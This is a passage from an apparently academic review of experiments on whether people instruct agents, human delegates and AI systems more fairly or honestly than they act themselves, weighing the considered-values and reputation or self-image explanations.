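Some of the oldest evidence that people don't always program agents more fairly than they act themselves comes from computer scientists who asked people to write negotiating programs. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite experiments by Barbara Grosz, Avshalom Elmalech, Efrat Manistersky and their colleagues in which people designed agents to negotiate or trade for them. The agents behaved more like the calculating player of game theory, who cares only about their own payoff, than people usually do, and in those settings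 this made them more selfish. The trust-revenge experiment by Azaria, Richardson and Rosenfeld is another example.

But being calculating is different from being demanding, and one experiment separates the two well. In *How Automated Agents Treat Humans and Other Automated Agents* (2008), Katz and Kraus had 147 computer science students play a board game, either directly or through a program they had written in Java. Each student could reach the goal square without help, but the other player needed two coloured chips that the student held. The other player accepted chips and never gave any back, although it had plenty to spare.

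A student who cared only about points would nevertheless send the two chips for nothing. Each chip was worth 15 points to its holder, the other player earned 200 points for reaching the goal, and each player's score included 90 percent of the other's. The student therefore gave up chips worth 30 points and gained 180 from the other player's success. But the greedy player would then finish with the higher score, so a student who resented being exploited would keep the chips.

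| Whom the student expected to face | Sent the chips when playing directly | Sent the chips through a program |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 33% | 68% |
| A computer agent | 67% | 57% |

When students thought they faced a person, their programs were about twice as likely as direct players to give the chips away (p < .01). If this counts as giving, it is one of the largest gaps in favour of agents in the literature. Katz and Kraus interpret the gap as the opposite of a concern for fairness, with the designers caring more about their score and less about how the other player treated them.

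The students told their agents to accept unfair treatment and take the points, which conflicts with de Melo's results on refusals. De Melo's participants and the students both decided in advance, so planning ahead does not by itself make people refuse unfair treatment. The students' grades depended on their scores, which may have made the task seem like an optimisation exercise. They also worked at home without a time limit, while the direct players sat in a computer laboratory, so the two groups differed in more than the use of an agent.

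However, the students did not treat the game purely as an exercise. Players could break their agreements, and about 24 percent of the programs written to face other programs would break some of them, compared with 5 percent of those written to face people. A designer who cared only about points would have had no obvious reason to keep more promises to people.

### Handing the decision to another person

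Economists have studied delegation to people for longer than delegation to machines, and have mostly found that delegating to people makes outcomes less generous. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three experiments in which principals repeatedly either shared money with a recipient themselves or hired an agent to do it. Recipients received significantly less when agents did the sharing, and in many cases close to nothing.

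Fernández Domingos and colleagues explain that principals tended to hire whichever agents gave away least, so an agent who wanted work had a reason to be stingy without being asked. The principal can feel that the agent made the decision, and the agent can feel that they only did what the principal wanted.

Gawn and Innes found something similar with a dictator game in which the dictator had only two options. According to Fernández Domingos and colleagues, the chance to delegate reduced generosity because some people who would have been generous when choosing directly hid behind the delegate. In an ultimatum game experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy, proposers earned more when they used a delegate whom they could reward for making unfair offers, partly because responders became more willing to accept such offers.

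Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured who gets the blame. Groups of four divided 20 points. The first player could choose an equal split of 5 points each, or an unequal one that gave 9 points each to the first and second players and 1 point each to the other two. The first player could also pass the choice to the second. In some versions, one of the two players who stood to lose could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

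When the second player chose the unequal split, the losers punished mainly the second player and barely punished the first, who had delegated the decision. First players seem to have anticipated this, because they delegated three times as often when punishment was possible as when it was not. About 40 percent of second players chose the unequal split, so a first player who delegated could expect 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.6 points before any punishment, compared with 5 from choosing the equal split. In a version where people played ten times, first players delegated more often with experience, and the losers did not learn to punish them for it.

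This is strong evidence that people delegate to avoid blame, but weaker evidence that delegation makes behaviour more selfish. Fernández Domingos and colleagues point out that when punishment was possible, fair outcomes were about as common with delegation as without it. The first players also gave no instructions; they handed over the decision, just as Hamman's principals hired someone to make it. De Melo's participants, in contrast, decided everything themselves and used the agent only to carry it out. They were about equally firm through human delegates and through programs, so whether the delegate makes the decision seems to matter more than whether the delegate is human.

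Delegating may shield people from some blame even when the delegate has no choice. Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Coffman in which a dictator could keep $10 directly or take it from an intermediary, who then had nothing left to pass on to the recipient. An observer could punish only the dictator, but punished less when the dictator went through the intermediary. Bartling and Fischbacher also let first players delegate to a die, and found that this shifted some of the blame to the die, though less than delegating to a person did. A program that follows exact rules could similarly shield the person it acts for.

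Delegation to people does not always reduce what they give, either. Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani found that it raised contributions and helped people coordinate in groups that had to reach a shared target. Their task resembles the collective-risk dilemma, in which people who used programs also tended to contribute more.

### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), examines the conflict between what people want from their own self-driving car and what they want from everyone else's. In a series of surveys, they asked Americans how a car should behave if it could save several pedestrians only by killing its passenger. Most approved of cars that would sacrifice the passenger and wanted other people to buy them, but preferred to ride in one that would protect its passenger.

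Suppose a car must kill either its single passenger or ten pedestrians. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the eleven has a one-in-eleven chance of dying if the car sacrifices its passenger, and a ten-in-eleven chance if it protects the passenger. Almost anyone in that position would choose the self-sacrificing car. But a buyer knows who the passenger will be. Each person is safest in a protective car when everyone else has a self-sacrificing one, but if everyone buys a protective car, more people die.

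This differs from the gap between instruction and action because the surveys asked only about programming a car, not driving one, and the answers changed with whose car it was. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, so they show what people say they would buy. But they suggest a limit to the car experiments by de Melo and colleagues, in which giving a prosocial instruction meant giving up some air conditioning, or the equivalent in a game. People who will program a machine to give up a little of their comfort may still refuse to program it to sacrifice their lives.

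### Agents built on language models

Few experiments have compared people's own choices with their instructions to language models, and the results are mixed. The most direct comparison is by Terrucha and Köbis, who presented their first results at a conference in Japan in June 2026. According to RC Trust, people made more prosocial choices in the dictator game when they delegated to AI than when they played themselves, but delegating made them less cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the snowdrift game. The participants kept full control, since they wrote the rules or prompts, set the goals or selected the training data.

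Both results are surprising, because experiments with human delegates had found less generosity in the dictator game, and the car experiments had found more cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. The results are preliminary, and without published percentages it is hard to say how large either effect is or whether language models behaved differently from the simpler agents in the study.

People who cooperate less aren't always more selfish. In the stag hunt, a person who holds back probably doubts that the other player will cooperate. In the dictator game, the other player has no choice to make, so this doubt doesn't arise. The results may therefore mean that delegating made people a little more generous and much less trusting. A simpler explanation is that they wanted to earn more. In all four games, participants were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more than playing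 the game themselves.

*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, by Tontrup and Sprigman, reports the opposite result in a dictator game. Participants divided $10 with a recipient and could involve ChatGPT in the decision if they spent extra time on the experiment. Many thought the AI could take on moral responsibility, and these people delegated to it, pursued their own interest more assertively and felt less moral discomfort. Because they chose to delegate, and gave up time to do it, they may already have been looking for an excuse. Terrucha and Köbis avoided that problem in the condition where delegation was compulsory.

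People may find it especially convenient to hand a hard decision to an AI. Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave participants a real choice about donations, modelled on the trolley problem, in which a person must decide whether to harm some people to save others. Participants delegated more often to an AI than to a human, whether the researchers described the decision in positive or negative terms. The experiment measured how readily people hand over a decision, so it provides little evidence about what they would have told the AI to do.

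In bargaining, a language model may get better results for everyone if the person it represents doesn't intervene. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes an experiment in which 243 people, in groups of three, played three bargaining games. A language model recommended moves in one game, commented on the player's own ideas in another, and could act for the player in the third. On each turn, participants decided privately whether to use it.

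The model's proposals created more total value for the group than people's own proposals did. When the model only gave advice, people changed or ignored much of it and went back to the kinds of trade they would have made anyway. When it acted for them, they could not interfere, and they seem to have earned somewhat more as a result, although the evidence for individual gains was only suggestive. The larger total came from the model's better-than-human skill at this game, not from instructions to be fair, and a larger total can still be divided very unequally. An outcome that looks more cooperative when agents act is therefore weak evidence of what their principals wanted, unless the principals chose the behaviour.

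### What differs between the two bodies of evidence

The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* lists as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest. The experiments differ in at least four ways that could matter, but none of them fully accounts for the mixed results. Vague instructions and a delegate who can take the blame both seem to encourage bad behaviour, yet a fifth of participants became dishonest when they wrote exact rules for a machine with no discretion. A clear norm doesn't guarantee good instructions either, since people gave dishonest instructions for reporting die rolls even though the norm against misreporting them is very clear. The kind of temptation fits the results somewhat better, because the clearest declines come from experiments on lying and most of the improvements come from experiments on sharing,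 but hired human agents and the first results from Terrucha and Köbis are exceptions.

| | Experiments that mostly found fairer or more cooperative instructions | Experiments that mostly found more selfish or less honest instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation | To keep tickets, money or comfort that could benefit others | To lie for a few cents (die rolls); to keep money (human delegates); to win a better deal (bargaining programs) |
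| How explicit the instruction is | Usually exact: an offer, a list of acceptable offers, or a rule for each round | From exact rules to a dial or training examples; human delegates often received no instructions at all |
| Who can take the blame | Mainly the principal, since the agent only carries out the choice | A human delegate who makes the choice, or a machine that works out how to meet a goal; mainly the principal when the rules are exact |
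| Whether there is a clear norm | Fairly clear for equal splits and equal contributions; less clear for refusing a poor offer | Very clear for reporting a die roll; clear for sharing money equally; weak in bargaining, where people expect each side to seek an advantage |

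## The view that instructing brings out considered values

A responder who sees an offer of 3 tickets out of 20 only has to decide whether she would rather have 3 tickets or none. If she instructs an agent, she has to decide about every possible offer from 0 to 20. Finding a rule, such as refusing anything below 7, is easier than considering each offer separately, but she then needs a reason to set the threshold at 7 rather than 2. De Melo and colleagues argue that people take this reason from a social norm, because comparing many cases makes them want their answers to be consistent, and a norm of equal division provides that consistency.

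On this view, the instruction expresses a considered preference, because the person has looked at the whole range of cases and found a principle she can accept for all of them. This is a stronger claim than saying she applied a norm. Rauhut and Winter, whom de Melo and colleagues cite, concluded that the strategy method is ideal for finding out people's social norms. But someone can know that others expect equal splits, fill in the list accordingly, and privately think that 3 tickets would have been fine.

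### An experiment without an agent

If surveying the cases makes people fairer, it should do so even when there is no agent to instruct. De Melo and colleagues tested this in Experiment 3 of their 2018 paper. They had 300 people respond to the same low offers, in the same two games, as in their other experiments on refusals. One group answered each offer when it arrived. A second went through the possible offers beforehand to customise an agent. A third also went through every offer from 0 to 20, but were asked only to report their decisions in advance.

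People who answered directly accepted 60 percent of the offers, compared with 45 percent for those who used an agent and 46 percent for those who filled in the list without one. Both groups that decided in advance differed significantly from the direct group (p = .018 for each). Most of the effect therefore seems to come from deciding in advance rather than from the machine. This fits the team's earlier finding that people were about as firm when acting through a human delegate as through a program.

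The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of the agent itself. Given the standard errors, people who used an agent could have accepted anywhere from about 12 points less to 10 points more than people who filled in the list without one. The best guess is that the agent contributed nothing to the 15-point gap, but it could have contributed a substantial part.

A more serious problem is that people who filled in the list both decided earlier and saw the low offers next to better ones. To separate the two effects, the researchers could have asked some people in advance about a single offer, such as whether they would accept 2 tickets. If those people had refused as often as people with the full list, seeing the offers together would not be the cause of the refusals.

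According to de Melo and colleagues, an older study by Blount and Bazerman asked responders about possible offers one at a time and found an even higher concern for fairness than when responders saw all the offers at once. If people refused 2 tickets only because 10 tickets appeared on the same screen, showing the offers separately should have weakened the effect. This is only limited evidence, because people can remember earlier offers and still compare them.

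### Deciding in advance in other experiments

Güth and Tietz suggested in 1990 that the strategy method strengthens people's concern for fairness. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, found support for this in a meta-analysis of 75 results from 37 papers. After they controlled for the size of the offer, the sum at stake and a few other features, the average rejection rate was about 13 percentage points higher in studies that used the strategy method, close to the 14 points in Experiment 3.

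The 13 points may rest on very little data. Only 12 of the 75 results (16 percent) came from the strategy method. Oosterbeek and colleagues had no rejection rate for nine results, and they explain that strategy-method studies usually report the lowest acceptable offer instead. If all nine come from such studies, only three strategy-method results include a rejection rate. The comparison also spans different experiments, with different participants and procedures.

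Those studies all asked responders for a cut-off below which they would refuse every offer, so nobody saw 2 and 10 together on a screen. If the higher rejection rate is real, the contrast between numbers on a screen can't fully explain it. A cut-off also forces people to adopt a single rule, which, according to the considered-values view, they do voluntarily when they instruct an agent.

Oosterbeek and colleagues found that proposers offered more in strategy-method studies, too. In these studies, the responders had to decide in advance. The proposers named an offer either way, and they may have raised it because they expected firmer refusals. If so, the finding would support de Melo's prediction that firm responders eventually get better offers, but it would not show that surveying the cases makes anyone more generous.

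If considering a list of cases produces the effect, a longer list should produce a larger effect. Brandts and Charness found the opposite in their survey, where the two methods seemed more likely to give different results when people had fewer cases to decide.

One ultimatum experiment in that survey directly contradicts Experiment 3. Oxoby and McLeish (2004) had people divide 10 units, and the average acceptance rate was similar whether people decided in advance or after receiving an offer. But people were much more willing to accept low offers when they decided in advance. About 39 percent said they would accept an offer of 2, while nobody who actually received that offer accepted it. For an offer of 3, about 50 percent said in advance that they would accept, and slightly over 10 percent of those who received it did. Very low offers are uncommon, so the figures for offers actually received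 probably come from few people, and Brandts and Charness did not have the data to test the difference.

Deciding in advance doesn't seem to make people give more, either. Brandts and Charness describe three studies that found no meaningful difference between the methods: a dictator game by Cason and Mui, a gift-giving game by Büchner and colleagues, and a common-pot game by Fischbacher and Gächter. In the common-pot game, average contributions were almost identical. These games resemble the experiments with self-driving cars and the collective-risk dilemma more closely than refusals do. If people cooperate more when they program a car, deciding beforehand is probably not in itself the reason.

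### Punishment and trust

In the experiments where the methods differed, Brandts and Charness found that people punished others substantially less when they decided in advance. This is a problem for the considered-values view, because refusing 3 tickets in the ultimatum game is a punishment, and people applying a fairness norm should have been at least as willing to enforce it in advance as in the moment.

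| What people did | On the spot | In advance |
|---|---|---|
| Punished an unfavourable choice that followed a misleading message | 56% | 28% |
| Punished an unfavourable choice that followed an honest message | 27% | 12% |
| Punished a selfish choice when punishing was cheap | 42% | 0% |
| Returned to a player who had trusted them with money | 12.6 units | 7.4 units |

The first two rows come from an earlier experiment by Brandts and Charness. Misleading messages roughly doubled the rate of punishment under both methods, so people who decided in advance still distinguished honest opponents from dishonest ones, but they were about half as willing to pay to punish. In the experiment with cheap punishment, by Brosig and colleagues, a player could give up 2 German marks to leave the other player 14 marks worse off. Falk and colleagues found something similar in a prisoner's dilemma. About as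 many cooperators punished under both methods, but their punishments were nearly twice as heavy when they decided on the spot.

A defender of the view can reply that anger drives these punishments and that a calmer person follows the norm without anger. The impunity game offers some support, because refusing an offer in that game costs the proposer nothing. In the 2017 experiment, de Melo and colleagues found that people accepted 65 percent of low offers in the impunity game and 19 percent in the ultimatum game. The effect of using a delegate did not differ significantly between the two games. People may therefore be firmer through a delegate partly on principle, although an experiment with 48 or 49 people in each group could easily miss a difference between the games.

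The reply does not work for the last row of the table. In that experiment, by Casari and Cason, a first player could pass on 10 units, which gave the second player 50, and the second player then decided how much to return. People who decided in advance returned less and were more likely to return nothing. Anger cannot explain why people who decided on the spot were more generous. Solnick found almost no difference in a similar game, so the result may not be general, but it is one of the few clear differences in giving, and it is the opposite of what the view predicts.

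### Whether people stand by their rules

If people's rules express considered preferences, people should keep to those rules when they get the chance to reconsider. A few experiments in the survey gave them that chance. Armantier asked responders in an ultimatum game for their lowest acceptable offer, then showed them the actual offer and let them ask for a change. Responders did so in only 5.9 percent of cases, most often when the offer fell just below their minimum. In a trust game by Fong and colleagues, 12 of 80 people paid a small fee to change their answer once the case arose. Six returned more than they had planned, and six returned less.

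People were less likely to stick to a rule they had taken from someone else. Offerman and colleagues recommended a harsh strategy to some of their participants, in which a player stops cooperating after another player fails to cooperate. Eight of 30 choices in this group departed from the strategy the participant had submitted, compared with three of 31 among people who had received no recommendation. Typically, these participants had adopted the harsh strategy and then cooperated when it ruled out cooperation. People can find a rule sensible and submit it without wanting to follow it themselves.

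The low rates of revision suggest that people mean what they say in advance, but if people nearly always act as they had planned, there is little gap left to explain. Stating a rule first might also anchor people to it when they would otherwise have acted differently. In that case, keeping to the rule may show reluctance to change their minds rather than endorsement. Brandts and Charness note this possibility, and these experiments can't rule it out.

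### Training an AI to be fair

People can also become firmer about low offers without filling in a list. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had 213 people respond to 24 offers of a share of $10, one at a time. Half the offers were described as coming from an AI and half from another participant. The researchers told about half the participants that their answers would train an AI they would face in a later session, and showed them a webcam icon as a reminder. These participants refused more of the offers between $1 and $3 than the control group did (p = .01). The two groups treated offers of $4 to $6 alike.

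Participants may have refused unfair offers so that the AI would make them fairer offers later. To test this, Treiman and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they told some participants that the AI would play against other people and never against them. These participants still refused more unfair offers than the control group, and about as many as participants who expected to face the AI themselves.

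Participants sacrificed very little. The researchers paid a bonus of 5 percent of the participant's earnings in one randomly chosen round. If all six amounts came up equally often, someone who refused every offer below $4 gave up about 5 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that larger stakes might change the result. They also suggest that participants might have trained the AI well for strangers in the hope that strangers would do the same for them.

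These experiments suggest a variant of the considered-values view, in which people choose differently because they are setting a rule for many encounters. Suppose an AI offers $3 out of $10 but would learn to offer $5 if refused. Refusing costs $3 today and gains $2 in each later encounter, so the gains exceed the loss after two later encounters. Someone deciding how the AI will treat people from now on therefore has a reason to refuse that a person facing a single offer lacks. She can act on that reason without having thought any more deeply about her values.

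The same reasoning could apply to an agent that will represent its principal many times. De Melo and colleagues rejected this explanation for their own experiments because those experiments ruled out repeat encounters. Their objection addresses the principal's own gain from future encounters, but it is less convincing if people care about how a rule affects others, as Treiman's second experiment suggests.

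But the variant doesn't easily explain two other findings. *TRIADS-funded group studies how AI changes human behavior*, a Washington University article, reports that the results were remarkably similar when the team told some participants that nobody in the study would face the AI they trained, even though a rule that applies to nobody can't improve anyone's offers. And in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, which reports five experiments, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) invited people back and told them that their answers would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept behaving the same way, and the researchers conclude that the behaviour had become a habit.

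It is also unclear how much thought went into the refusals. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the researchers did not ask participants about their motives, and Kool says there that people may simply have followed a natural tendency to refuse unfair offers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, then tested this in three more experiments. This time the AI would learn to respond to offers, and some participants would later make offers to it. Those participants could profit by accepting low offers during training, so that the AI would learn to accept them too. They refused unfair offers instead, and the researchers conclude that they relied more on intuition than deliberation.

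This is evidence, though not decisive, against the idea that people refuse because they have thought the matter through. The design treats deliberation as a search for the most profitable answer, but someone who thought hard and decided that she did not want to train a pushover, or to exploit one, would also have refused. The result shows that people did not choose the most profitable option, but they could have refused either automatically or after reflection.

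### Whether thinking makes people more selfish

Some psychologists doubt that deliberation makes people fairer. Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012), in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, had people play a common-pot game and found that those who decided quickly contributed more. They argued that people cooperate by habit because cooperation usually pays in daily life, and that reflection lets them notice that cooperation does not pay in a single game with strangers. If so, people who program a self-driving car should leave the air conditioning on more often than people who decide at each stop, which is the opposite of what the car experiments found.

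The finding has not replicated well. In 2017, Bouwmeester and colleagues published a replication by 21 laboratories, in which time pressure changed average contributions by less than half a percentage point, compared with 8.6 points in the original data. About two-thirds of the people under time pressure had missed the deadline. Excluding them, as the original analysis did, produces a difference of about 10 points. But people who answer in time may differ from those who don't, so the remaining groups are no longer comparable.

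Meta-analyses disagree for a similar reason, since their results depend heavily on which studies they include. Rand (2016) combined 67 studies and found about 17 percent more cooperation when researchers encouraged intuition in games where cooperating could not benefit the player. Kvarven and colleagues (2020) combined 82 experiments and found a smaller effect, which disappeared when they removed six experiments that had prompted people to rely on emotion. This leaves little support for the claim that thinking makes people less cooperative. But the same evidence is a problem for the considered-values view, because extra thought can't explain why people cooperate more through agents if it has little effect on cooperation in either direction.

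The evidence that reflection makes people more lenient is stronger for refusals. Grimm and Mengel (2011) found that responders accepted fewer than 20 percent of low offers when they answered immediately, and 60 to 80 percent after waiting about ten minutes. In *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*, people who were better at checking their first, intuitive answer to a problem were more willing to accept low offers. The same paper cites studies in which meditators, people who had deliberately reappraised their emotions, and people who had taken a sedative accepted more unfair offers than others. Most researchers interpret refusals as a preference for fair treatment (Bieleke, Gollwitzer and colleagues, 2017), and these results suggest that the preference is often strongest while people are still annoyed.

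This can be reconciled with Experiment 3. Someone who waits ten minutes after a bad offer is still thinking about that offer, and 3 tickets may start to look better than none, while someone with a list is thinking about which offers to accept. They may reach different answers because they are answering different questions, not because one has thought longer. An experiment could check this by giving some people the list and very little time, and others a single offer and plenty of time.

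If people program agents more fairly because they are making rules, and not because they are thinking harder, then their instructions are less clearly more considered than their own choices. Someone who spends ten minutes on a real offer has also considered it. Whether either answer should have more authority over an agent is a separate question. The effect of reflection may also differ between people. Chen and Krajbich (2018) found that deliberation made prosocial people more selfish and selfish people more prosocial, so these changes may cancel out in a group's average.

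Making rules does not reliably lead people to a norm, either. The participants who wrote die-roll rules for a machine had to go through all six cases, yet about a quarter of them asked for false reports. Always reporting a six is a consistent rule, so being consistent leads people toward fairness only if they are already looking for a fair rule. Students who wrote bargaining programs for a grade seem to have looked for a profitable one.

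## The view that instructing protects reputation and self-image

On this view, people instruct agents more fairly than they act because a written instruction is explicit and lasting, and so reveals more about its author than a passing act does. Someone who hands a stranger 3 of her 20 tickets can tell herself later that she was in a hurry. That excuse is weaker if she typed the 3 into an agent's settings, because she had time to choose the number and anyone can look it up.

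De Melo and colleagues proposed a version of this view in 2016, when they called an agent a "persistent representation of the person's values". They were thinking of what other people would conclude about that person. But people may also want to look good to the experimenter or to themselves, and anonymity does not hide them equally from all three audiences.

### How an act becomes a signal

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole developed much of the theory. In the version that Bénabou, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns*, set out, a person who can do a good deed (*a* = 1) or not do it (*a* = 0) receives

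(*v* × *e* − *c*) × *a* + *μ* × *v̂*(*a*)

Here *e* is the benefit to others, *v* is how much she really cares about that benefit, and *c* is what she gives up to provide it. The term *v̂*(*a*) is how much an observer would think she cares after seeing what she did, and *μ* is how much that opinion matters to her.

Suppose she could give a stranger 4 extra tickets, and a ticket in the stranger's hands is worth 0.7 of a ticket to her. By giving, she would lose 4 tickets and get the equivalent of 2.8 back, a net loss of 1.2. If giving would also raise the observer's estimate of *v* from 0.4 to 0.8, she would gain 0.4 × *μ* from the better image. When *μ* is 2, that gain is 0.8, which is less than her loss, so she keeps the tickets. When *μ* is 4, the gain is 1.6, so she gives them away. On the reputation and self-image view, instructing an agent raises *μ* but doesn't change her concern for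 the stranger. On the considered-values view, the instruction expresses that concern better.

A person can send a signal to herself, according to Bénabou and Tirole, because she knows why she acted only at the time. Later the feeling fades, and she has to work out what kind of person she is from what she remembers doing. A deed she is likely to forget is therefore a poor signal. Bénabou and Henkel (2025), in *Identity as Self-Image*, describe an experiment in which people remembered giving more in dictator games than they had, but made no such error when a computer had chosen for them. A written instruction would presumably be harder to misremember.

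Image concerns could also explain why so many people give exactly half. Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, assume that people care about fairness to different degrees but all want to seem fair. In their model, those who would privately prefer to give a little less than half give half anyway, because giving less would make them look less fair. In their experiment, the dictator's choice was sometimes replaced at random with a transfer of almost nothing, and the recipient could not tell whether this had happened. The more likely this replacement was, the more dictators chose the same tiny transfer themselves, and the fewer gave half.

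Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) gave people a different excuse. As Bénabou and Henkel explain, dictators chose between taking $6 and taking $5. When they knew that the recipient would get $1 if they took the $6 and $5 if they took the $5, 74 percent took the $5. Other dictators knew only that the recipient's two payoffs were equally likely to be in this order or swapped, and could click a button to find out at no cost. Only 56 percent clicked, and 87 percent of those who didn't took the $6.

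The original study was small, but a later meta-analysis of 22 studies with 6,531 participants found that 40 percent of people avoided such information. Self-image explains only part of this. Exley and Kessler repeated the game but gave the dictator's payoff to a third person, so that ignorance could no longer excuse selfishness, and many people still avoided the information. They attribute 19 to 34 percent of the avoidance to self-image.

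### The cost of spelling it out

People behave less selfishly when they have to state the selfish choice. In the original game, a person could stay ignorant by doing nothing. Bénabou and Henkel report that when Grossman made people actively choose ignorance, almost nobody did. Similarly, Adena and Huck found that opera customers booking tickets online donated more to disadvantaged schoolchildren if they could skip the request only by ticking "I have donated already" or "No, thank you". In either case, the opera house could see who had donated, so the extra embarrassment was probably private.

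Köbis and colleagues had the same effect in mind when they predicted that people would lie more about die rolls if they could give vague instructions than if they had to give exact ones. In their account, people hold back from lying because they don't want to see themselves, or be seen, as dishonest.

In a simple model of this prediction, *s* is the moral cost, in cents, of telling a lie outright, and *k* measures how explicitly a person has to state the lie. She cheats only if the gain is larger than *k* × *s*. In the die-roll task, reporting ten sixes earned 25 cents more than reporting honestly. Suppose that *s* varies evenly across people from 0 to 100 cents and that cheating is all or nothing.

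| How people report | *k* | They cheat if *s* is below | Share who are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a goal on a dial | 0.3 | 83 cents | 17% |
| Choosing training examples | 0.5 | 50 cents | 50% |
| Writing exact rules | 1 | 25 cents | 75% |
| Reporting for themselves | 1 | 25 cents | 75% |

The real shares were about 15, 50, 75 and 95 percent. The close match in the first three rows is not evidence for the model, because some choice of *k* would fit almost any three shares. The model does predict their order, because any *k* that rises with explicitness makes the dial the least honest of the three methods and exact rules the most honest.

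The last row is wrong. It gives *k* the same value as for exact rules, as Köbis and colleagues had expected. For 95 percent of people to be honest when they report for themselves, *k* would have to be 5, meaning that lying in person would feel five times as bad as writing the same lie into a rule.

The number of lies does not fully explain the gap. Someone who reports ten sixes enters at most ten false numbers, while someone who writes the equivalent rules enters five. If each false entry is equally bad, lying in person is at most twice as bad as lying through rules, and at most 87.5 percent of people would be honest.

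If instructions are more revealing than acts, the moral-cost model has a bigger problem, because *k* should then be higher for rules than for direct reports, and people who write rules should be more honest than people who report for themselves. Perhaps delegating even to a machine with no discretion relieves people of some responsibility, but then it should also have made people less generous through agents in the ticket experiment. The moral-cost model therefore explains why vague instructions lead to more dishonesty than exact ones, but it doesn't explain well why instructing differs from acting.

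### Whether anonymity rules the view out

De Melo and colleagues dropped the social-image explanation in 2018 because their participants were anonymous. They told participants nothing about who the other players were, and they relied on Amazon Mechanical Turk to hide participants' names from the researchers. They still thought it plausible that social image affects how people program agents in other settings.

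The argument works better for people's reputation with the other players than with the experimenters. The researchers awarded lottery tickets according to each person's choices, so they must have been able to link the choices to an account, if not to a name. They also recruited only people with high approval rates on earlier tasks, who may have wanted to protect those rates.

Hoffman, McCabe and Smith ran experiments in which neither the other players nor the experimenters could identify who had made an offer. According to de Melo and colleagues, people then offered much less than when they were identifiable. People therefore seem to treat experimenters as an audience, so the Mechanical Turk participants may not have felt entirely unobserved.

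Generosity does not disappear under these double-blind conditions, though. Bénabou and Henkel cite an experiment by Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder in which dictators still gave. They also describe Larson and Capra's double-blind version of the game with the button, in which 53 percent of people avoided finding out what the recipient would get. Not knowing gave them an excuse, which they would not have needed if they cared only about other people's opinions.

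Anonymity does not prevent self-signalling, because people still know what they chose. Two experiments reviewed by Bénabou and Henkel show how much people can mind making a statement that nobody will trace to them. In one, Bursztyn and colleagues offered Pakistani men about a fifth of a day's wage to anonymously tick a box expressing gratitude to the US government, and between a quarter and a third refused. In the other, 40 percent of a sample of German students would not click on "I support the destruction of the environment", although they understood that the click would only send €15 to a charity for children with cancer.

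These people were protecting a political or moral identity, and splitting lottery tickets may not threaten anyone's identity in the same way. More direct tests have found little evidence of self-signalling. Van der Weele and von Siemens gave people a bracelet after a decision about donating, and promised some of them a bonus for returning two weeks later with the bracelet intact. A bracelet that people had to keep should have reminded them of their decision and given them a reason to make one they would be happy to remember, but it had no significant effect on donations. Grossman ran dictator games in which some choices took effect for certain and others only one time in three. Being generous to feel good about oneself costs less on average when the choice will probably not take effect, but people were only slightly more generous in those games, and the difference was not significant.

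The theory also fits the ticket experiment poorly because it emphasizes that instructions are explicit and lasting. Proposers in both groups just named a number, and the agent had nothing left to do after making the offer, so the instruction was hardly more explicit or lasting than an offer made in person. Self-signalling may matter more for an agent that bargains for its owner for years, with settings she sees every time she opens it.

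### Single choices and lists

Image concerns can also make a list of instructions less generous than a single choice. Bénabou and colleagues had 697 people in Bonn choose between taking money and sending €350 to a charity that treats tuberculosis in India, enough to save one life on average. Some made one choice, between the donation and €100. Others filled in a list, choosing between the donation and each sum from €0 to €200 in steps of €10. They knew that only one row, drawn at random, could count.

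The researchers also varied who would know what each person had chosen. In some sessions, a participant who had taken no part in the decisions handed out the pay in sealed envelopes, so not even the experimenters could tell who had made which choices. In others, people had to read their choices aloud to a committee of three.

| Share who preferred the donation to €100 | Single choice | List |
|---|---|---|
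| Double-blind payment | 59% | 48% |
| Committee watching | 63% | 72% |

Neither the fall in the first row nor the rise in the second is significant at the 5 percent level on its own (p = .065 and .070), but the difference between the two changes is significant at the 1 percent level. When the researchers replaced the donation with a morally neutral voucher for the university shop, the single choice and the list gave similar results.

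The theory explains the reversal. Suppose that half of people are like Alice, who values the donation at €120, and half are like Bob, who values it at €60. When nobody is watching, thinking of himself as an average person is worth €4 to Bob, and thinking of himself as someone like Alice is worth €8. If he has to choose between €62 for himself and the donation, he donates, because he gives up €2 more than the donation is worth to him but gains €4 in self-image.

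To resemble Alice on the list, he would have to turn down every sum up to €120. The draw falls between €60 and €120 about 30 percent of the time, and he would then overpay by €30 on average, so the expected cost is €9. That is more than the €8 he would gain, so he takes any sum above €60.

Suppose the committee is now watching and the two gains are €50 and €100. Turning down every sum on the list costs Bob an expected €49, because about 70 percent of the time the draw exceeds €60, and he then gives up an average of €70 more than the donation is worth to him. If everyone else turns down every sum, he does too, because looking average gains him €50. But if someone offers him a single sum of €165, he takes it, because turning it down would cost him €105 more than the donation is worth to him, which exceeds any image gain. A list lets him turn down even the largest sums when he will probably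 have to give up only a smaller one.

An agent's settings often resemble the list. If the comparison holds, principals should be more generous than people who act directly when they expect others to read their instructions, and slightly less generous when they expect privacy. De Melo's responders filled in their lists anonymously and were firmer than people who acted directly. This result does not contradict the theory outright, because a refusal gives the other player nothing, but it does not support the theory either.

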